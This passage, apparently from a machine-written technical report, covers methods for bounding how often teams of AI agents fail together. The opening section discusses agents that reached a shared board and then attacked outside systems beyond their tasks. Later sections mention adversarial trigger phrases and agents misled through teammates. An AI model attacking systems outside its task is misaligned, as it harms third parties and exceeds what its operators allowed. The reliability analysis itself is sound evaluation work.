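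That difference alone still wouldn't measure dependence. Contact might raise every agent's chance of attacking from 5% to 90% and leave their decisions otherwise independent. Testers would also have to compare how much the number of attackers varies from group to group. If n agents each attack independently with probability p, the variance of that number is np(1 − p). If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by the same factor that reduces the effective size of a voting committee,

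1 + (n − 1)ρ.

In groups of 100 agents, even a correlation of 0.1 between agents makes the variance in the number of attackers per group 10.9 times as large as it would be if agents acted independently. The standard deviation would be more than three times as large, with hardly any attackers in some groups and a great many in others. If the connected groups showed this pattern and the isolated groups did not, contact would be the likely cause. A single group of 1,200 can't show this pattern, no matter how many messages investigators read.

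OpenAI's existing records might allow a rougher comparison. Some agents probably had the same unsolved tasks but never found the board, and the share of them that targeted outside systems on their own would give a baseline. This baseline would be biased if the agents that found the board were also the most persistent, which seems likely because OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to agents that used very large amounts of reasoning. The comparison would therefore have to match agents on both task and amount of reasoning.

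## Calculating a bound on joint failure from test data

The most direct way to bound joint failure is to run the whole team on a sample of tasks and count how often it fails under its own failure rule. Testers don't need to know why the agents fail together, because the counts reflect whatever dependence exists. But joint failures can be rare, and it takes many runs to show that a failure rate is low. Testers who can't run that many, or can't run all the agents together, have to work from partial measurements, and their bound has to allow for anything those measurements don't determine.

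### Testing the whole team

If a team has no failures in N runs, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound p on the team's failure rate again solves (1 − p)^N = δ. At 95% confidence, p is roughly 3/N.

| Limit on the team's failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.0125% | about 24,000 | about 38,000 |

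The last row is the rate at which agents A, B and C would all fail if their failures were independent (0.05³ = 0.000125). Even a team with exactly this joint failure rate would have only a 5% chance of completing the 24,000 runs without a joint failure. For a 90% chance, all three agents would have to fail together on no more than about one task in 227,000. Few operators could justify such a test, so it makes more sense to base the limit on the risk they can accept.

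Showing that the independence product is wrong takes far fewer runs. Under the common-source mixture with ρ = 0.2, all three agents fail on about 1% of tasks, so 300 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one such task. If failures were independent, the chance would be under 4%, so a single triple failure in 300 runs is a good reason not to multiply the agents' failure rates. Li uses the same formula to plan pipeline audits and proves that other methods can't do much better. At this joint failure rate, any method with 95% confidence needs at least 227 runs for a 95% chance of showing that joint failures occur.

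Certification usually takes more runs than the table shows, because even good teams sometimes fail. A team that fails on 3% of tasks has only a one-in-six chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing a 5% limit, it needs about 1,000 runs, and a team that fails on 4% of tasks needs about 4,600. Li proves that the required number of runs grows with the inverse square of the margin between the true failure rate and the limit, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of runs.

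The runs must be independent draws from the tasks the team will face, as with a single agent's certificate, but the agents don't have to be independent of each other. A's and B's failures can be correlated to any degree within a run, provided that the result of one run doesn't affect the next. A team that carries memory from task to task may violate this assumption.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption by checking whether each result in their data was related to those of the ten runs before it. In the worst of 19 series, 115 runs carried about as much information as 100 independent ones. They then recalculated their certificates as if 150 runs were equivalent to 100 independent ones. This lowered the certified success rate by 2.7 percentage points for a four-agent team and by less than 0.4 points for their two-agent teams. The same allowance would lengthen the 24,000-run test to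 36,000 runs.

### What pair data add

Sometimes testers have run every pair of agents on shared tasks but have never run all three together. Suppose A, B and C each fail on 5% of tasks and every pair fails together on 1.2%. Let t be the unknown probability that all three fail. The other probabilities then follow by subtraction:

| Pattern | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three fail | t |
| Only A and B fail (the same for each other pair) | 0.012 − t |
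| Only A fails (the same for B and for C) | 0.026 + t |
| Nobody fails | 0.886 − t |

No probability can be negative, so t must lie between 0 and 0.012. Finding the highest or lowest value of a quantity under constraints like these is called linear programming, because the unknowns are only ever added, subtracted or multiplied by fixed numbers. Here there is only one unknown, and we can read the answers off the table:

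| The team fails if | Formula | Range with pair data | Upper limit without pair data | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three fail | t | 0 to 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.000125 |
| at least two fail | 0.036 − 2t | 0.012 to 0.036 | 0.075 | 0.00725 |
| any agent fails | 0.114 + t | 0.114 to 0.126 | 0.15 | 0.143 |

The pair data show that assuming independence is too optimistic for the majority vote, because even the lowest possible failure rate, 0.012, is above the 0.00725 that independence predicts. They also show that the assumption is too pessimistic for the series team. They don't show whether it is too optimistic or too pessimistic for the team that fails only if all three agents do, because the independence product lies inside the range of possible failure rates.

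The worst case also depends on the failure rule. The vote fails most often when t is 0, and the other two teams fail most often when t is 0.012. An analyst therefore has to solve the program separately for each rule. Measuring t would remove the uncertainty.

### From exact rates to a sample

In practice, testers only have estimates of the pair rates. Bhardwaj and colleagues deal with this in three steps:

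1. Run the agents on shared tasks and count how often each agent, each pair and, if possible, each group of three succeeds. (Once the individual rates are known, joint success rates and co-failure rates carry the same information.)
2. Calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for each rate. With J rates and a total allowance η for error, each end of each interval may be wrong with probability η/(2J).
3. Search all joint laws whose rates fall inside every interval, and report the lowest team success rate among them.

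With probability at least 1 − η, every interval contains its true rate. In that case, the search includes the true joint law, so the team can't do worse than the reported minimum. The method makes no assumption about how the agents' failures depend on each other.

Four copies of one model attempted 717 tasks, and all four succeeded on 53.3% of them. At 95% confidence, the program certified a joint success rate of only 24.55% from the four individual rates and six pair rates. Adding the four triple rates raised the certified rate to 41.16%.

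Most of the gap between 53.3% and 24.55% comes from sampling error. If the sample rates were exact, the pair data would place the team's success rate between 50.8% and 55.7%, and the triple data would place it between 52.7% and 53.4%. The certificate is much lower because the search can set every rate to the least favorable value in its interval at the same time, which is very unlikely in reality.

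Since all four workers ran on the same tasks, we can also calculate the bound from a direct count. About 382 successes in 717 runs give a lower limit of about 50% at the same confidence, nine points higher than the limit from the triple data. The linear program is therefore a substitute for when we can't test the whole team.

The same is true of the running example. Suppose A, B and C are tested on the same 2,000 tasks. Each pair fails together on 24 of them, all three fail on 20, and at least two fail on 32. The table gives the upper limits at 95% confidence.

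| | Failure rate in the sample | Limit from the three pair counts | Limit from a direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 1.00% | 1.83% | 1.45% |
| At least two fail | 1.60% | 5.50% | 2.14% |

For the fully redundant team, pair counts give a limit on joint failure nearly as low as a direct count does. For the vote, the limit from pair counts is more than twice as high as the limit from a direct count, because the same pair counts could occur if every joint failure involved exactly two agents.

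The program also grows quickly with the size of the team, because each added agent doubles the number of failure patterns. There are 8 patterns for three agents, 16 for four and about a million billion for fifty. Bhardwaj and colleagues solve the four-agent case in milliseconds. For larger teams, they suggest dividing the team into parts and combining the parts' certificates, but they haven't measured how much looser the resulting bound would be.

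The calculation is simpler if the failure rule depends only on how many agents fail. The unknowns are then the probabilities of zero failures, one failure and so on, so a team of fifty has 51 unknowns. The constraints are the sum of the individual failure rates and the sum of the pair rates. The resulting bound is valid but may be looser, because these sums leave out which agents fail together. The analyst still needs test data for all 1,225 pairs.

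Adding rates to the program can, in principle, lower the certificate, because each extra rate takes a share of the error allowance and so widens all the other intervals. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by dividing the allowance in advance among all the rates they might use. With pair data only, this lowered the certificate from 24.55% to 23.57%, but further measurements can only raise it.

### Confidently wrong

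Fitting a Gaussian copula to the same pair data gives a single estimate instead of a range, with a much narrower margin of error. However, many joint distributions can share the same pair rates, and fitting the copula means assuming one of them without evidence that it is correct.

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with three agents that each succeed on 60% of tasks, with both members of any pair succeeding on 46.5%. The copula matching these rates gives a 0.392 probability that all three succeed, while the linear program bounds it between 0.330 and 0.465. They constructed the distribution at the lower bound, in which all three agents fail on 26.5% of tasks and there is no task on which exactly one succeeds. The copula predicts a triple failure on only 20.4% of tasks, so it is too optimistic here for both fully redundant and series teams.

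They then drew samples from each distribution and calculated a lower limit for the series team's success rate, at a nominal 95% confidence. The table shows how often the limit was correct in 200 repetitions.

| Tasks in each sample | Copula limit, data from the copula | Copula limit, data from the other law | Linear-program limit, either law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% | 100% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% | 100% |
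| 1,000 | 96% | 3% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% | 100% |

If the data come from the other law, a larger sample makes the copula limit worse. The margin of error shrinks around 0.392 with the square root of the sample size, but the true value is 0.330. In a small sample, the margin is sometimes wide enough to include the true value by chance. The analyst cannot detect this error from the pair data, because the two laws have identical pair rates. Only testing all three agents together can distinguish them.

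(An earlier version of the preprint reported this collapse in data simulated from the copula itself, where it can't occur. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out and correct the mistake.)

The other law is a worst case chosen to show what can go wrong, and a copula fitted to real agents may be much closer to the truth. For the four copies on 717 tasks, the measured pair rates allowed a range only about five percentage points wide, so any model matching those rates would be within about five points of the sample's true value. A fitted copula is still useful for planning a test or deciding whether triple data would be worth collecting. But a certificate shouldn't rely on it unless testers have also checked its predictions for the larger groups that matter to the failure rule.

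### Several limits at once

If three certificates each have 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%, so the guaranteed confidence that all three hold is only 85%. It rises to 85.7% (0.95³) if the tests used separate random samples.

The Bonferroni correction restores 95% overall confidence by dividing the permitted error among the certificates. Each of the three tests then needs 98.3% confidence, which takes 80 clean runs instead of 59 for a 5% limit. The number of runs per test grows slowly with the number of limits. Covering all 1,013 groups of two or more in a ten-agent team would take 194 clean runs per group, a little over three times the 59 needed for a single group.

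To certify a series team from separate tests, an analyst has to add up the agents' failure limits as well as the chances that each limit is wrong. If the three agents may together cause a team failure rate of 5%, each gets a limit of 1.67%. Showing that each agent meets its limit at 98.3% confidence, which gives 95% confidence for the team, takes 244 clean runs of each agent. Testing the assembled team takes 59 clean runs for the same 5% limit and 95% confidence.

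Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate intervals for each agent's success rate that hold for every agent at once. Their agents learn strategies for games in which each has its own goal, such as reaching a target without a collision. The researchers freeze the strategies, play fresh episodes and estimate how often each agent meets its goal. Fresh episodes matter because the strategies may look better than they are on episodes that influenced the training. The intervals don't cover the chance that several agents miss their goals in the same episode. But the method tracks all the agents in every episode, so testers could count joint failures from the same records without running more episodes.

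### Joint regions for trajectories

So far, this report has treated each agent as either passing or failing. With robots, it is often more useful to know how far they stray from their predicted paths. Conformal prediction uses a sample of past errors to set a limit on future ones. Testers run the team n times, give each run a score based on the size of its errors, and take one of the highest scores as the limit. If future runs come from the same distribution, few will exceed the limit.

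To get a guarantee for the whole team, testers must give each run a single score that covers all the agents. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) uses the largest error made by any agent at any time as the score, so the resulting region contains all the agents' paths at once. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) lets the operator choose how many robots may exceed the limit. If five robots track a target and one may lose it, the score is their second-largest error.

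The score therefore depends on the failure rule. Suppose A, B and C miss their planned positions by 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4 meters in one run. The score is 1.4 if the team needs all three robots, 0.5 if it needs two, and 0.2 if it needs only one. The robots' errors may depend on each other in any way, because each run contributes only one score.

The sample size n is the number of runs, not the number of robots. Cherenson and Panagou's method requires (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, where α is the permitted share of future runs above the limit and δ is the chance that the limit is too low. With both at 5%, the smallest n that works is 59, and the limit is the highest score in the sample. Five robots would produce 295 individual errors over those runs, but these would count as only 59 observations.

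Standard conformal prediction needs only 19 runs for a 5% rate, but its guarantee is weaker. A new run has a 1-in-20 chance of scoring higher than all 19 earlier runs, averaged over all the samples testers might have drawn. The chance could be well above 5% for the sample they drew. The 59 runs give 95% confidence that the limit meets the 5% rate for the operator's particular team and sample.

With a conformal limit, unlike a Clopper–Pearson bound, testers fix the failure rate in advance and calculate the corresponding size of error. They might find that all three robots stay within 1.8 meters of their paths on 95% of runs. Whether 1.8 meters is safe depends on how close the robots come to people and to each other.

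The limit can also be unnecessarily wide. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) points out that taking the largest error gives every quantity the same margin, even if one normally varies by centimeters and another by meters. Cherenson and Panagou reduce this problem by calculating a separate limit for each class of robot, such as ground vehicles and drones. Their guarantee then applies to each class separately, so an operator who needs all the limits to hold at once still has to apply the Bonferroni correction.

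Using the limit may change the errors it is supposed to cover. If robots keep a wider distance because of it, they move differently and see different things. Cherenson and Panagou add an allowance for the largest change in score that a new limit could cause. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) deals with the case where some agents switch to a new policy and the others react to them. Its method gives more weight to old runs that would be more likely under the new policy. Without this adjustment, coverage dropped by up to 20% in the paper's tests. The weights are estimates, so errors in them can weaken the guarantee.

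### Stopping a test early

A test with a fixed number of runs loses its guarantee if testers stop as soon as the results look good. Anyone who repeats the 59-run test until it shows no failures will eventually certify a team that fails on 10% of tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a certificate that remains valid no matter how testers decide when to stop. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the team isn't good enough.

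Suppose the team has to succeed on more than 95% of tasks, so p₀ = 0.95. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each run by

1 + λ(y − p₀),

where y is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails. The tester chooses λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the result. The team receives its certificate when the stake reaches 20. If the team's chance of success is never above 95%, no bet is better than fair, and a player in such a game has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. That limit applies to the whole test, including every moment at which the tester might have stopped.

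With λ = 1, each success raises the stake by 5%, and a team with no failures passes after 62 runs, only three more than in the fixed test. But one failure reduces the stake by 95%, which cancels the gain from about 61 successes. With λ = 0.5, a team with no failures needs 122 runs, but each failure cancels only about 26 successes. A large λ therefore suits a team that almost never fails, but a smaller one is better when the failure rate is closer to the limit.

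Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated 8,000 teams with a success rate of exactly 80%, the rate they had to beat to be certified. The method wrongly certified at most 4.7% of them with any of the six bet sizes. The average wait for a certificate ranged from 15 runs with the largest bet to 404 with the smallest. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe this as the penalty for a badly chosen bet, but all these certificates were false, so the waits don't measure how quickly a good team would pass.

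The largest bet can be a bad choice for a good team. Suppose a team succeeds on 95% of tasks and has to beat 80%. With the largest bet in the simulation, each success raises the stake by about 25% and each failure reduces it by 99%. The stake tends to shrink over time, so a team that fails early will probably never be certified. With a bet half that size, the team would pass after about 40 runs on average. Testers who don't know how good the team is can divide the stake among several bets. If they divide it equally among six, the total is always at least one sixth of what the best of those bets would have produced with the whole stake.

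The method uses the team's overall result, so it makes no assumption about dependence between agents. It also allows some dependence between runs, but it can't handle a hidden condition that makes all the runs turn out the same way. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a single coin toss that decides whether the team always succeeds or always fails. The team's success rate is 50% before the toss, but in half of all tests the method would quickly certify a higher rate.

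Because the guarantee covers the whole test, the team keeps its certificate even if it starts failing later. Bhardwaj and colleagues fed their software 340 consecutive failures after it had issued a certificate, and the software correctly left the certificate in place. The certificate is evidence that the team's chance of success was above the required rate at some point during the test. To find out whether it is still above that rate, an operator has to keep testing.

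*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a band around the observed failure rate that is meant to contain the true rate after every run, with a total error chance of at most δ. The band can be used to reject a bad system as well as approve a good one. But because it is equally wide for rare and common failures, certifying a 5% limit would take 1,222 runs without a failure, about twenty times as many as the bet with λ = 1. The formula also allows error chances of about δ, δ/2, δ/3 and so on each time the sample doubles. These add up to more than δ, so the band would have to be even wider to be valid for tests of any length.

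A small safety margin requires a long test, even if the test can stop early. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) proves that the expected length of any such test grows with the inverse square of the margin, as Li found for tests of fixed length.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | How loose the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct count of team failures | All agents on the same tasks | Runs are independent | Sampling error only |
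| Separate certificates, added up | Each agent alone | Runs are independent | Very loose for redundant teams |
| Linear program | Pairs or larger groups on shared tasks | Runs are independent | Moderate to very loose, depending on the groups and the failure rule |
| Fitted copula | Pairs on shared tasks | The copula describes the real dependence | Narrow, but possibly wrong |
| Joint conformal region | Size of every agent's error in each run | Future runs resemble past ones | Loose if agents' errors differ in scale |
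| Betting certificate | Team result after each run | No hidden condition decides many runs at once | Depends on the bet |

If all the agents can run together, a direct count usually works best. Testers who want to stop early can apply the betting method to the same results. Recording each agent's result as well as the team's takes little extra work and lets an analyst recalculate the bound if the failure rule changes.

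The linear program is useful when agents come from different vendors or when only pairs of agents have been tested together. Li compared using separate certificates with auditing the whole system directly in the two-stage intrusion-detection pipeline. With a large enough sample, the direct audit gave a failure limit 13.7% lower than the sum of the two stages' limits. Combining separate certificates with a measured overlap gave a limit only 0.6% lower than the sum. With too small a sample, even the direct audit gave a higher limit than the sum, because its sampling error was larger than the gain.

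A direct count is meaningless if it combines agents' results from different tasks, and no statistical check can reliably detect this afterwards. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software therefore uses the linear program unless the operator explicitly confirms that the whole team ran together. A wrong confirmation may produce a false certificate, whereas forgetting to confirm only makes the certificate weaker than necessary. The linear program does not help if the pair data also mix results from different tasks, so testers need to keep the task identifiers for each agent's results.

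## What a joint certificate must state about harm, tasks and change

Suppose testers have run agents A, B and C on the same 2,000 tasks and correctly calculated an upper limit on how often at least two of them fail. The limit is a share of tasks, so a joint failure that costs $10 counts as much as one that costs $1 million. It also applies only to tasks like those in the test, and only while the system stays the same.

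### Putting a price on errors

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* proposes a deployment test called the Blind-Spot Gate, which combines how often errors occur with what they cost. It has five steps:

1. Run the team in a simulator without errors and measure b₀, the benefit compared with a safe fallback, such as ignoring beliefs about teammates.
2. Replay the same episodes with one injected error at a time. The change in benefit from error u is c_u.
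3. Replay them with two injected errors. The interaction I_uv is the change from both errors together minus the two separate changes.
4. From test data on the real agents, estimate how often each error occurs (q_u) and how often each pair occurs together (q_uv).
5. Calculate the expected benefit, b₀ + Σ q_u c_u + Σ q_uv I_uv, and deploy the team only if it is positive.

Suppose the team that can absorb one deviation but loses $10,000 when two or more agents deviate earns $100 per task. Single errors cost nothing, and each pair has an interaction of −$10,000. If the agents failed independently, each pair would fail together on 0.25% of tasks, and the expected benefit would be 100 − 3 × 0.0025 × 10,000 = $25. Under the common-source mixture with ρ = 0.2, each pair fails together on 1.2% of tasks, and the expected benefit is 100 − 360 = −$260. The gate therefore rejects a team that it would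 have approved under the independence assumption.

Rejection is correct here, but the true expected benefit is −$58. The gate underestimates the benefit because it considers only pairs, so it counts a triple failure as three pair losses. If the team earned $200 per task, its true expected benefit would be $42, and the gate would still reject it. The gate can also overestimate the benefit. If the team lost $100,000 only when all three agents failed, no injected pair would cause a loss, and the gate would approve the team despite an expected loss of about $1,010 per task.

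The researchers compared the gate with simpler rules on 57 combinations of language-model team and game setting. They made each decision from a random half of the episodes, scored it on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits. A false approval is significant if the team's benefit on the held-out half is below zero by more than chance would explain.

| Rule | Significant false approvals per split | Splits with at least one | Significant false rejections per split |
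|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 3.2 | 20 of 20 | 5.0 |
| Costs of single errors | 8.6 | 20 of 20 | 1.7 |
| Single errors and pairs, assuming independence | 1.5 | 13 of 20 | 1.3 |
| The gate, with measured dependence | 0.0 | 0 of 20 | 2.0 |
| Direct test of the team, with a 95% bound | 0.0 | 0 of 20 | 1.8 |

Counting only the harm from single errors was worse than using accuracy, because most of the harm from a shared mistake is in the pair terms. Using measured dependence removed the remaining false approvals but led to more false rejections. The 20 splits reuse the same episodes, and the researchers had developed the gate on these settings, so the result is much weaker evidence than 20 independent successes.

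Two preregistered tests used modules that had played no part in the gate's development. One was a Bayesian module for Hanabi that infers each player's convention from how players respond to hints. The accuracy threshold produced a significant false approval in 17 of 20 splits, compared with one split for the gate and five for the gate without its dependence term. The researchers had predicted that the gate would produce none. Its one false approval occurred in a setting where the module's accuracy (85.1%) was just above the threshold (84.5%), and a direct test of the team produced the same false approval.

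The other test used seven trained classifiers in task assignment. The accuracy threshold rejected all 21 settings, although at least 18 were beneficial. The gate approved 19 of them on average. Accounting for measured dependence changed none of these decisions, because the classifiers' errors were nearly independent.

The gate needs a simulator that accepts injected errors, and it assumes that errors are no more likely at moments when they are especially harmful. It produces an estimate, not a bound, and becomes unreliable above about four errors per episode. It is most useful when testers have few runs of the real team. With ten Hanabi games, its decisions lost less of the achievable benefit than decisions based on direct measurement (0.034 compared with 0.053). The two methods performed equally well at 40 games, and direct measurement was better from 80 games onward.

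### When the mix of tasks changes

Zhao (2026, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*) points out that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, depending on how often each enters inputs that trigger its faults. Engineers call how often each kind of input occurs the operational profile.

In the earlier model with easy and hard tasks, each agent fails on 1% of easy tasks and 41% of hard ones, and the agents fail independently of each other given the task. The table shows the effect of doubling the share of hard tasks without changing the agents.

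| | 10% hard tasks | 20% hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent fails | 5% | 9% |
| Any agent fails | 10.6% | 18.3% |
| At least two fail | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| All three fail | 0.69% | 1.38% |
| All three fail, if independent | 0.0125% | 0.073% |

The triple-failure rate doubles, while cubing the new individual rates would predict a nearly sixfold increase. The ratio of the true rate to the rate predicted by assuming independence falls from 55 to 19. The ratio therefore depends on the tasks as well as the agents, so an operator can't measure it once and apply it to other work.

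The failure rates within each class of task still apply when the mix of tasks changes. All three agents fail together on 6.89% of hard tasks and one in a million easy ones, so if a fraction h of tasks are hard, the triple-failure rate is 0.0689h + 0.000001(1 − h). If a certificate gives a joint failure limit for each class, an operator can calculate the overall limit for a new mix without testing again.

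The share h of hard tasks is an estimate. For a usage log of M tasks, of which m are hard, Tunctürk and colleagues put the expected share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to beliefs held before seeing the log. With 10 hard tasks out of 98 and s = 2, the range is 10% to 12%, and the triple-failure rate is between 0.69% and 0.83%. This range allows for different prior beliefs but not for sampling error. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the share is about 17% at 95% confidence, which raises the triple-failure rate to about 1.2%. A certificate should use such a limit and count the chance that the limit is wrong toward the total error allowance.

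For their chemical readers, Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of substances have a single hazard statement. Allowing any share from 5% to 35% widened the predicted range of team failure from 2.6 percentage points to 3.8. Uncertainty about the readers still contributed more to that range than uncertainty about the mix of substances, so the researchers would gain more from testing the readers on further substances than from logging more use. But they sorted substances by the number of statements in the official record, which is part of the answer the readers have to find. An operator would need to sort incoming tasks by a feature that is visible beforehand, and Tunctürk and colleagues suggest molecular size.

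Tests designed to find faults usually contain too many hard tasks to give a failure rate directly. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Testers who found a hundred such faults would learn little about reliability. They can still use a hard test set if they know how it differs from normal use. If half of the test tasks are hard but only 10% of real ones are, they can give each hard result a weight of 0.2 and each easy result a weight of 1.8.

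### When someone chooses the tasks

An attacker can deliberately choose tasks that the agents are likely to fail. In the example, an attacker who sends only hard tasks gets a wrong majority 37% of the time, compared with 3.7% for ordinary users. Ten such attempts give the attacker a 99% chance of at least one wrong majority.

Suppose a phrase that occurs in one in a million ordinary tasks makes all three agents fail. Even a test with 24,000 runs would have only a 2.4% chance of including it. The phrase adds almost nothing to the joint failure rate in ordinary use, but an attacker who discovers it can make the team fail every time.

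*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes reliability from security, which requires a threat model specifying what an attacker can see and change. Testers could then bound the team's failure rate for the worst inputs within those limits, as certified smoothing does for small disturbances. If they can't, they can report how often a named set of attacks succeeded in a given number of attempts. This is useful, but it doesn't bound the failure rate a better attacker could cause.

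Attackers may also reach an agent through its teammates. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* cites work in which separate true statements led an agent to a false belief, so a filter that checks each message for falsehoods could let them all through. The paper proposes tracing every instruction between agents back to a verified person and describes this as the most urgent extension of its single-agent design.

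### New models, tools and links

Bhardwaj and colleagues define a certificate as a bound together with its assumptions and scope. The scope consists of the task distribution, the model versions and how the agents connect, and the certificate does not apply outside it. They warn against software that silently reuses a certificate for a new model.

An update can change which tasks an agent fails without changing how many. Suppose A and B each fail on 500 of 10,000 tasks and fail together on 25. An update to A corrects 400 of its failures and introduces 400 new ones, all on tasks that B fails. A still fails on 5% of tasks, so retesting it alone would not detect that the pair now fails together on at least 400.

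Replacing a model does produce this kind of turnover. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one of the prompts tested, Llama 3.1 misjudged 6.7% of the cases that Llama 3 had judged correctly, while Llama 3 misjudged 21.8% of the cases that Llama 3.1 judged correctly. Upgrading to Llama 3.1 was therefore an improvement overall, but it introduced new errors. The paper doesn't measure how these errors overlap with a teammate's.

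A new shared tool can do more damage than an update to one agent. Suppose A, B and C fail independently on 5% of tasks and then all start to use a database that makes all three fail on 1%. Each agent's failure rate rises to 5.95%, which might be mistaken for sampling error in a small test. The rate at which all three fail rises from 0.0125% to 1.01%, an 81-fold increase. The source of a change may also be easy to overlook. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of agents that control 3D printing, where the documentation they received changed when their operators moved them to a new printer.

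Communication links can affect joint failure even if every agent and tool stays the same. In the Hanabi tests, teams in which each observer had its own sample from one model scored 0.15 to 0.19 below equally accurate teams with independent errors. When all observers shared a single sample, the shortfall was 0.20 to 0.36. A link can also change how often each agent fails, as it did in the population of agents that judged security alerts.

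*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes an expiry rule for a monitoring system, under which a new model version suspends the agent until it passes validation again. The two highest-risk tiers allow no exceptions. Operators can apply this rule only if they know the model has changed. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) warns that cloud providers may alter a model without notice and recommends fixing the model identifier, logging it with every decision and replaying recorded cases after each update. Replaying them can reveal a change, but engineers may have tuned the system on those cases, so the results don't provide a new failure rate.

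If the old version of a team is still available, the operator can extend its certificate to the new version by running both on fresh tasks and comparing their final outputs. When the outputs are the same, both versions succeed or both fail, so the new failure rate can exceed the old one by at most the share of tasks on which the outputs differ. If the outputs match on 300 randomly drawn tasks, that share is below 1% at 95% confidence. The operator can then add one percentage point to the old limit, although the combined confidence falls to 90%. The comparison still requires running the whole team again, but nobody has to work out the correct answers.

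### The step that combines the answers

Tunctürk and colleagues recommend testing the voting step like any other component, because a team can't fail less often than its voting step. They note that sending disagreements to a person avoids some voting errors but adds another component that can fail. They also recommend testing what happens when an agent is unavailable, since a lost call contributed to their only failed vote. Suppose three independent agents each have a 5% failure rate, one of them is unavailable on 1% of tasks, and the remaining two must then both be right. The team fails on 9.75% of the tasks with a missing agent, and these failures make up about an eighth of its total.

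Many teams use another language model to combine the agents' answers. Bhardwaj and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover this case, because their voting step is ordinary code. In the example with 10% hard tasks, suppose the combining model also fails on 1% of easy tasks and 41% of hard ones, and that the team fails whenever it does. The team then fails on 7.2% of tasks, which is worse than the 5% of a single agent. Multiplying the average success rates would imply a failure rate of 8.5%. This is too high because the vote and the combining model tend to fail on the same hard tasks, and a task on which both fail counts as only one team failure.

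A model that combines the agents' outputs also needs a fixed version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that scoring severity shifted in all five of its comparisons between successive versions of essay-scoring models. The simplest way to include such effects is to judge the team's final output, because the count of team failures then includes failures from the combining step.

### A specimen certificate

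Suppose agents A, B and C vote on whether a company should pay an invoice, and any invoice in a foreign currency counts as a hard task. In the 2,000-task sample from the previous section, at least two agents failed on 32 tasks. The voting code made no errors, so the final decision was wrong on the same 32.

The team got 24 of the 200 hard invoices in the sample wrong, and 8 of the 1,800 routine ones. At 97.5% confidence for each class, the upper limits on the error rates are 17.3% and 0.87%, and both hold together with at least 95% confidence. If at most 12% of invoices are hard, the team fails on at most 0.12 × 17.3% + 0.88 × 0.87% ≈ 2.9% of them. For the tested mix alone, the direct count gives a smaller upper limit of 2.14%, so allowing the mix to vary raises the limit.

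| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Failure rule | The team fails if its final decision to pay or refuse is wrong. With correct voting code, this means that at least two agents fail. |
| Joint bound | The team fails on at most 2.9% of invoices, at 95% confidence. |
| Harm | No payment exceeds $1,000, and a wrong refusal costs less than that. The expected loss is at most $29 per invoice. |
| Test distribution | 2,000 invoices drawn at random from the previous three months, with answers checked by two accountants. The bound applies while at most 12% of invoices are in a foreign currency. |
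| Assumptions | Test runs are independent, and failure rates within each class stay the same. The bound makes no assumption about dependence between agents. |
| Known shared causes | A and B run the same model. All three agents read the same scan and supplier database, so one fault in either source can mislead all of them. |
| Permitted communication | Agents can't exchange messages or see one another's votes. Each starts every invoice without memory of earlier ones. |
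| Unavailable agents | If a call fails, a clerk decides. The bound doesn't cover the clerk's decisions. |
| Attackers | The bound doesn't cover invoices written to deceive the agents. A separate security test must address them. |
| Versions | The operator fixes and logs the model identifiers, settings, prompts, tools, database interface and voting code. |
| Expiry | The certificate expires after six months, or at once if any listed version, data source or communication link changes. The operator suspends it if more than 12% of a month's invoices are hard. |

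If the share of hard invoices rises to 20%, the operator can recalculate the bound from the same test results, which gives about 4.2%. If C moves to a new model, the operator has to run all three agents together again.
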